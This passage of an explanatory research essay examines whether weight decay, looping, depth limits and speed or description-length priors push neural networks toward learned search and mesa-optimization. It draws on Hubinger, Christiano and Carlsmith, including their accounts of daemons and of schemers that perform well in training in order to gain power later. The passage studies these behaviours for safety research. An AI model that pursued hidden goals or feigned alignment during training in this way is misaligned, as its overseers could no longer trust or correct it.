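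12 × e^(11.1f),

where f is the share of the network's capacity that the labels take up. At 10% of capacity, memorizing takes about 37 passes, and at 50% it takes about 3,100. A network that needs 300 passes to learn the general rule would memorize first in one case and generalize first in the other.

Song and Ye measured only shares between about 2% and 51%, and a language model's training text exceeds its capacity many times over, so the formula does not extend that far. But the direction of the effect suggests that a large model is unlikely to build a complete table of its training text that weight decay could later remove. It may still memorize passages that appear often, and weight decay could matter for those.

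### A different optimizer, a different norm

The argument about weight norms also depends on the optimizer. Muon, a newer alternative to Adam for weight matrices, replaces each update with a nearby matrix whose singular values are all 1. With decoupled weight decay, one step is

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηU,

where η is the learning rate and U is the update. The largest singular value of W can grow by at most η per step, while decay shrinks it by ηλ times its current size. In the basic version of the method, the two balance at 1/λ, so with λ = 0.1 no singular value can stay above 10.

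This limits the largest singular value, not the sum of the squared singular values. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a matrix with a hundred singular values of 10 both satisfy it, although their squared norms are 100 and 10,000. If this limit is the main constraint on the weights, Muon pushes a network toward using few directions less strongly than a squared-norm penalty would. That would weaken the part of the compression argument that relies on low rank, but this is an inference from the update rule that experiments would have to confirm.

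Liu and colleagues included Muon in their tests of the effective learning rate. In one test, they trained two models with Muon, one with its weight norms held constant and the other with weight decay. After they adjusted only the second model's learning rate to match the first, the average difference in loss was 0.0012. Under Muon, too, weight decay seems to affect the loss mostly through the effective learning rate. They did not examine circuits, so their results don't show whether Muon favors heuristics, exact algorithms or search.

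### Written reasoning as a loop

An ordinary transformer is unrolled within a single pass, but a language model that writes out its reasoning applies the same weights again for each new token, with the earlier tokens as input. Longer reasoning therefore needs no extra parameters. A model that writes down its partial paths needs weights for only one step of a search, so its weight norm should be closer to that of the looped maze solver than to that of the unrolled one.

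Musat cites earlier proofs that a transformer able to write intermediate tokens can run any program, even with fixed-precision weights. Musat's theorem on short programs depends on this property, so a similar theorem for written reasoning is plausible, though Musat's own proof covers a different kind of loop.

Pretraining also doesn't run this full loop. The model predicts each token of an existing text, and the loss doesn't depend on anything the model has written. It learns a search step only if that helps predict text in which people have written out such steps. The full loop affects training only later, when developers reward a model for the final answer it reaches after writing its own reasoning. By then the model has learned most of what it knows from text, so any weight decay in this later stage acts on circuits formed in pretraining.

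Experiments by Han and colleagues offer some evidence that weight decay helps large language models. They pretrained models with different decay constants, then trained them further on six sets of questions with written-out reasoning in mathematics, medicine and other subjects. Models pretrained with constants above 0.1 did better afterward. The best constant was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for the one trained on 140, even though the 0.3 model had a slightly higher loss after pretraining than the model with the default. But decay also improved results on tests of commonsense and language understanding, which don't require many steps of reasoning. The results therefore suggest that stronger decay makes a model easier to teach in general, but they aren't evidence that the model learned to search.

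### Reasoning without writing it down

How much search a model could do inside its weights alone depends on how many steps it can take without writing. One measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that time horizons without chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. The evaluation group METR originally estimated a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could reason in writing, about twice as fast as Redwood Research's overall trend. At those rates, two years would multiply the horizon by about 16 with written reasoning and by about 4 without it. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Redwood Research attributes most of the progress since then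 to written reasoning.

Models have nevertheless become better at reasoning without writing out the steps. In a separate test, Redwood Research found that recent models can chain together two or three stored facts this way. Wang and colleagues' small transformers could do so only for the kinds of combination they had trained on. Two or three steps would still be very few for a search that had to take its steps one after another.

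The most capable models chained facts much better when the prompt included filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no information about the problem. In Redwood Research's tests on fairly easy competition mathematics, filler tokens raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% when it answered without written reasoning. Earlier studies had found no such benefit in models released before 2024. Filler tokens give each layer more positions to work with but don't add layers. A model could use the extra positions to compute several things in parallel, much as graph transformers extend many paths at once. The filler may also help simply by changing how the model interprets the prompt.

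These measurements only roughly indicate how many steps a model takes. Redwood Research had no human timings for the mathematics problems it used to measure a time horizon, so it had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical school competition entrant would need for each one. The broader set of benchmarks also includes factual recall questions, so part of the growth in time horizons without written reasoning could come from models knowing more answers rather than taking more steps.

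## Would stronger simplicity pressure make mesa-optimizers more likely?

Developers choose weight decay, architecture and training data mainly for performance, but these choices may also affect whether a model learns to search. According to the argument that simplicity pressure produces mesa-optimizers, a norm penalty favors compact solutions, and the most compact solution to the task is a search that accepts an objective instead of having one fixed task built in. Under this argument, a model that contains such a search is a mesa-optimizer.

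If each step had a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the whole argument would have a 24% chance. Mesa-optimizers could be more likely than that, because networks can learn search for reasons other than simplicity pressure, as the Sokoban networks did with almost no norm penalty.

### From a small norm to an internal objective

The link between a small norm and a compact solution is strongest for the looped networks in Musat's theorem and much weaker for language models, where weight decay acts mostly through the effective learning rate. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives another reason to expect compact solutions. Carlsmith distinguishes how long a network's algorithm would be if written in a language like Python from how many parameters the network uses to run it. An algorithm that needs fewer parameters leaves more free for other work, so training should favor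 it even without weight decay. An unrolled network needs separate parameters for each step, so this counts against a long search.

Even if a norm penalty favors compact solutions, a stronger penalty doesn't necessarily favor search more. Let C(f) be the data loss of a function and R(f) its norm cost, and suppose that training always finds the best function. Call it f₁ under a weak penalty λ₁ and f₂ under a stronger penalty λ₂. Each is the best at its own strength, so

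C(f₁) + λ₁R(f₁) ≤ C(f₂) + λ₁R(f₂) and C(f₂) + λ₂R(f₂) ≤ C(f₁) + λ₂R(f₁).

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(R(f₂) − R(f₁)) ≤ 0, so the stronger penalty never leads to a larger norm. The first inequality then implies that f₂ fits the training data no better than f₁.

Strengthening the penalty can therefore replace heuristics with search only if the search has the smaller norm and fits the training data no better. This might happen if the heuristics match chance patterns that the search does not fit. In the unrolled maze example, the search has the larger norm and the better fit, so a strong enough penalty replaces it with rules. However, real training doesn't always reach the best function. The toy networks left their memorized solutions sooner under stronger decay, so a stronger penalty could make search appear earlier when the penalty favors search.

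The claim that the most compact solution is a search is most convincing when running time is unlimited. Evan Hubinger considers that case in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He thinks the simplest program for a sufficiently complex task is likely to be an optimizer that uses vast amounts of computation to pursue a very simple objective. He adds that this doesn't carry over straightforwardly to actual machine learning systems, which have limited computation. Some compact solutions that researchers have found in trained networks, such as the formula for modular addition and the table of ages, don't use search.

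Weight decay can also favor a search with a fixed objective over one that accepts different objectives. Suppose a maze search with a built-in scoring rule adds 200 units to the squared norm, and one that reads its scoring rule from the input adds 250. If every training maze requires the shortest route, weight decay favors the built-in rule. If half require the route with the fewest turns instead, two separate searches would add 400 units, while the flexible search would still add only 250. Varying the maze layouts without varying the objective doesn't create this advantage, although a search that calls itself to reach intermediate goals would also benefit from accepting different goals.

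The definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires a mesa-optimizer to have an objective represented inside the system. A network can therefore be a mesa-optimizer without general-purpose search, which takes its objective as an input, and the Sokoban network is arguably an example. Good performance on varied tasks doesn't show that a network is a mesa-optimizer. *Scheming AIs* describes a model trained to answer short user requests, which could earn much of its reward through local heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention. Carlsmith also mentions AlphaStar, which adapts flexibly enough to win at StarCraft but is brittle in other ways. Even if simplicity pressure produced a learned search, it wouldn't guarantee that the search pursued the objective the developers intended.

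### Can the smallest Boolean circuit be a mesa-optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues expect description-length penalties to favor mesa-optimizers and running-time penalties to disfavor them. They write that a model that learns the output for each input separately can never be a mesa-optimizer, while a training process that finds the program with the shortest source code might well produce one. On running time, they conjecture that neither the Boolean circuit with the fewest gates that solves a problem nor the one with the smallest depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, can be a mesa-optimizer.

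Paul Christiano had asked a narrower question in *Open question* (2018). He worried about what he called daemons, algorithms that have their own goal and predict well only because doing so currently serves that goal. He was fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that favors short programs no matter how long they take to run, and he attributed this to "too much compute". But he suspected that the fastest way to solve a problem would not involve a daemon.

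His reason is that a daemon does unnecessary work. Suppose a Boolean circuit uses 10,000 gates to predict something and another 500 to work out whether predicting well serves its goal. During training, the answer is always yes, so a circuit without those 500 gates would make the same predictions. The circuit with the daemon is therefore not the smallest one that makes them.

This reasoning removes the circuit's motive for predicting well but doesn't change how it predicts. The remaining 10,000 gates could still generate candidate predictions and compare them. The smallest Boolean circuit could therefore be free of daemons and still be a mesa-optimizer. This makes the conjecture by Hubinger and colleagues stronger than Christiano's, so it needs more support.

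Even the narrower claim is hard to prove. The natural approach is to find a procedure that turns any Boolean circuit containing a daemon into a smaller one without the daemon. But Christiano points out that no efficient procedure could do this if the daemon's reasoning were cryptographically scrambled, which is possible.

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* presents a construction against Christiano's suggestion. Hubinger starts with a large family of tasks, such as classifying an image using the labeled examples supplied with it. A Boolean circuit could store a separate classifier for each task. But if each classifier takes 50,000 gates and a general learning procedure takes 10 million, the learning procedure is smaller once there are more than 200 tasks. Hubinger assumes that the smallest Boolean circuit for the whole family works in a similar way, searching for a good policy for each task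 and then running it. He also assumes that for at least one task the search finds a policy that misbehaves as a daemon would.

He then combines the family into a single task. Each episode begins in one of the original tasks, chosen at random, and stays there with the same actions and rewards. A Boolean circuit's average score on the combined task equals its average score across the original tasks, so the smallest circuit that reaches any required average is the same for the combined task as for the family. There is therefore a single task for which the smallest Boolean circuit that reaches the required average sometimes finds and runs a misbehaving policy.

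The construction works because the size requirement applies to the whole Boolean circuit, not to the policies it finds. A fast search tends to find the policies that are easiest to reach, which are not necessarily the fastest to run. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". A requirement that makes the inner search look for small Boolean circuits too would be one solution, but he leaves open whether one exists.

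A commenter noticed that the formal proof never uses the assumption that the smallest Boolean circuit searches. The proof would work for any property of a policy, and it shows only that the question has the same answer for families of tasks as for single tasks. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but said that the search story makes its assumptions plausible. The conjecture about mesa-optimizers doesn't need the combining step, because if the smallest Boolean circuit for a family of tasks searches through policies for a good one, it is already a mesa-optimizer. The dispute is therefore about whether such families exist.

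Another commenter doubted that they do, because writing the right policies directly into the Boolean circuit would be faster than searching for them. Hubinger answered that a table of policies would eventually be too large. For finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, for example, he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent. The commenter accepted that a table would lose when the set of inputs is infinite, but still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics. In the commenter's view, people use learning algorithms because they don't know enough to write down the heuristics, not because learning is fastest.

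Singh and colleagues trained transformers on tasks much like those in Hubinger's family. The transformers solved them by copying the label of a matching image rather than searching through classifiers. A similar task with no matching example might still require a search.

The conjecture therefore remains open, and it bears only indirectly on real training. Christiano thought his question had little importance in itself, because almost every realistic training method strongly favors simplicity, for example through weight sharing. He valued it as practice for more important problems.

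### Parameters saved and steps spent

Carlsmith tries to estimate how preferences for simplicity and speed would trade off in a large network. He compares goal-directed models that do well in training as a way to gain power later, which he calls schemers, with ones that do well for more direct reasons, such as wanting reward. Many goals could motivate scheming, so training might find a schemer with an especially simple goal. But a schemer also has to reason from that goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training.

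To estimate how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal, Carlsmith imagines a model with a trillion parameters that uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as "honesty". Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model. This overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs to understand what its trainers want, so it saves parameters only by pointing to a simpler concept that the model already has. Pointing to one of 2⁵⁰ possible concepts would take about 50 bits, which at one parameter per bit is a twenty-billionth of the model.

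To estimate the speed disadvantage, he imagines a network that can take at most about 10,000 sequential steps. If the extra reasoning takes ten of them, it uses about 0.1% of the computation available for the task. He thinks a saving of 0.0001% of the parameters probably doesn't outweigh this. He calls the calculation hazy. The model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with other work, or store its conclusion in memory instead of deriving it each time. He also thinks that differences this small could easily be "in the noise" compared with choices such as when to stop training.

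This comparison is little direct evidence about whether networks will learn to search, because Carlsmith assumes that all the models are already goal-directed. But the same accounting applies to a choice between search and heuristics, where the differences could be much larger and hard to dismiss as noise. A search might replace a whole collection of rules and save a substantial share of the parameters. It could also use a substantial share of the computation, as in Vendrov's example, where judging a single candidate took a tenth of the computation available to the network.

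Carlsmith also questions whether speed and simplicity are separate considerations, because the extra reasoning might need its own parameters. In an unrolled network, any sequential search needs such parameters, so a norm penalty and a running-time penalty both discourage it. The contrast Hubinger and colleagues draw between speed and simplicity is much clearer in a looped network.

### Penalties on running time

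A developer could try to discourage learned search by penalizing running time directly. A preference for solutions that run quickly is called a speed prior. Hubinger says in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) that moving toward one would probably make models safer, but he doubts it would be enough alone and worries that the models would perform worse.

Hubinger's main concern is generalization. Suppose that a network has to predict the movements of 100 balls in a box, and that during training each ball collides only with the six balls that start closest to it. Checking every pair for collisions takes 4,950 checks at each moment, while checking only neighboring pairs takes 300. A running-time penalty favors the shorter list of checks, which works on the training data but fails once the balls mix. A description-length penalty favors the general rule, because it doesn't have to specify which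 pairs to check. Hubinger acknowledges that training data in which the balls mix should fix the problem.

A strong enough penalty on running time might produce only a lookup table. It also favors replacing a loop with a fixed number of copies of its steps, which fails when a new problem needs more steps than any training example did. Weakening the penalty and adding a preference for simplicity avoids this, but the developer then has to find the right balance between the two. Hubinger suggests that counting the gates in a Boolean circuit might provide a natural balance, because each gate also adds to the circuit's description. Listing each gate's operation and two inputs for a circuit of 10,000 gates takes about 29 bits per gate, or 290,000 bits. A small circuit therefore always has a fairly short description, although a large circuit can have a short description too.

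Evidence from trained networks is mixed. If we measure a network's running time by its size, the fastest network that fits the data is the smallest. Double descent experiments suggest that this network generalizes especially badly, because it sits at the peak in error. A commenter objected that these experiments mostly vary a network's width, which hardly changes how many steps it takes. Hubinger notes that networks with a wide range of width-to-depth ratios perform about equally well, so limiting depth might have little effect on performance.

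A depth limit would be easy to impose, but it might not prevent search that runs in parallel. At the rate that Ye and colleagues proved for a simplified transformer, 12 layers can find connections across 531,441 links, and six layers can still find them across 729. A depth limit would be much more restrictive for searches whose steps depend on one another. However, when graphs were too large for a network's layers, training moved the network toward counting links instead of following them. This is the most direct experimental evidence that limited depth can favor a heuristic over an exact procedure.

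The effect of a time penalty also depends on how it measures time. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022), by Paul Colognese, argues that penalizing the computation a model uses during training disfavors deceptive programs. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a literature review, reports that Colognese also concluded that a penalty on average running time should work better than one on the maximum. If a network may take up to 1,000 steps and an easy input needs only 100, a penalty on the maximum leaves 900 steps that the network can use for anything, while a penalty on the average applies to every extra step. An ordinary transformer is closer to the maximum case, since its depth is fixed and finishing early brings no benefit.

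The review also describes ways to implement such a penalty. A developer could gradually enlarge a network until it performs well enough, limit how much a model writes in a scratchpad, or add a loss term that rewards the network for reaching its answer in an early layer. According to the review, most of these methods are uncompetitive, and a network trained to answer early could still do unwanted reasoning in the layers before its answer. The methods are weaker still if a model keeps information between tasks, because it can then spread its computation over many of them. The review also notes that many of the arguments lack precise proofs and that it isn't clear how well they apply to neural networks.

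Theory suggests that a speed prior doesn't have to ruin prediction. *Loss bounds and time complexity for speed priors*, by Filan, Leike and Hutter, proves that their version can predict sequences drawn from any probability distribution that can be estimated in polynomial time, which covers a very broad range of patterns. But computing this prior takes doubly exponential time, roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for an input of length n, so it is far too slow to use in training.

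### What a developer can change

The table lists the main choices that might affect learned search. The second column gives the expected direction of each effect, based in most cases more on argument than on controlled experiments.

| Choice | Expected effect on search | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight decay | Unclear; could favor search in looped networks and rules in unrolled ones | Replaced memorized sums with a formula, but also pushed small networks away from exact counting | Underfitting if too strong |
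| Looped instead of unrolled layers | More search | Musat's theorem; the looped Sokoban network did better on harder levels, but differed in other ways | Worse recall of facts in one large comparison |
| Limited depth | Less sequential search; smaller effect on parallel search | Graph transformers fell back on counting links | Failure on problems that need more steps |
| Penalty on total running time | Less search | Theoretical arguments | Memorization and shortcuts that fail on new data |
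| Description-length penalty | More search where the shortest solution is a search | Preserved exact counting, which is not a search | Gradient descent cannot lower it directly |
| More varied training data | More search | Toy model; Sokoban networks trained on 900,000 levels, with no less varied set for comparison | Usually improves generalization, but needs more data and capacity |
| Search written by programmers | Less need for the network to learn its own | Argument by Hubinger and colleagues | The system as a whole still searches |

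Looping has the clearest theoretical case for making mesa-optimizers more likely, because it lets a network with a short description run for a long time. Hubinger and colleagues also expect networks that can store and recall intermediate results to be more likely to become mesa-optimizers, since memory gives them more time to finish a computation. The strongest form of memory would keep information from one task to the next, which they described in 2019 as completely hypothetical. A developer could avoid loops and memory, but looped networks also combined stored facts in ways that ordinary transformers failed to learn, so removing the loop would lose some generalization along with whatever search it encourages.

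A description-length penalty is the most direct test of the compression argument, but the existing evidence doesn't show whether it favors search. In the experiments by Abudy and colleagues, the penalty preserved exact counters, which don't compare candidates. To test whether it favors mesa-optimizers, researchers could choose a task for which they know both a short search procedure and a short non-search procedure, then measure which one the penalty selects. Mazes with loops would be a reasonable choice because dead-end filling alone can't solve them.

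Training data may matter more than any penalty. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building many narrow systems instead of one general system, because a restricted set of tasks should favor search less. They also think a network could learn search by modeling people, who often act as optimizers. To predict people, the network may have to represent how they choose between options, and it could reuse that machinery for its own choices. Language models train on text that people wrote, so this could affect them even if weight decay did not. The mechanism is plausible, but Hubinger and colleagues offer no experiment to support it. Removing human behavior from the data would also remove much of what makes a language model useful.

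Programmers can also supply the search themselves, as they do in chess engines. Hubinger and colleagues propose that a network might then provide only the objective while ordinary code does the optimizing. A built-in search reduces the benefit of learning a second one inside the network but doesn't eliminate it. Leela Chess Zero's network learned to look ahead even though the engine already has a tree search.

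### How much simplicity should worry developers

Hubinger takes the more worried view in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* According to *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of the talk, he argues that gradient descent is biased toward simple models and that this bias favors deceptive ones. A deceptive model in this sense already pursues a goal, so the argument assumes some form of internal optimization. According to the summary, biasing models toward less computation is unlikely to be a workable remedy, because the models would not be competitive.

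Hubinger also expects simplicity pressure to grow as networks get larger. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger thinks of a bigger model as having more computation available, which lets simpler algorithms run for longer. As developers build bigger models, training would then increasingly favor simple algorithms. Part of Hubinger's evidence is double descent, but Carlsmith passes on Rohin Shah's objection that current language models don't fit their training data, unlike networks past the double descent peak. Widening a network also adds parallel computation without adding sequential steps, so a larger model doesn't necessarily have time for a longer search.

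Vendrov and others who expect heuristics to win emphasize that computation stays limited at any network size. Carlsmith adds an argument about specialization, though he puts little weight on it. Someone who loves laying bricks will probably do it better than an equally able person who does it only for the pay, because the first person's tastes and habits are all about bricks. Likewise, a network that spends its capacity on heuristics for the task might outperform one that works everything out from a distant goal. But the analogy is as much about whether the goal is the task itself or something more distant as about whether the network searches, and a search that uses good heuristics could have both advantages.

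A participant in the discussion *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity* limits his doubt to optimizers that arise within a single pass through a network. He thinks researchers have done a lot of poorly grounded work that assumes such optimizers are likely, but he expects agency from larger systems built around models. This view fits the evidence about running time quite well, because when a model writes out its reasoning or runs inside a program that calls it repeatedly, the fixed limit on computation applies to each step but not to the whole process.

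The disagreement about what developers should do also involves generalization. Pressure toward simple solutions helped small networks replace memorized answers with rules that work on new data, and developers want that whether or not the pressure sometimes leads to search. Hubinger acknowledges in his discussion of speed priors that the penalties most likely to discourage search also tend to encourage memorization. A developer who weakened simplicity pressure to avoid mesa-optimizers would lose generalization on some tasks and might not reduce learned search.
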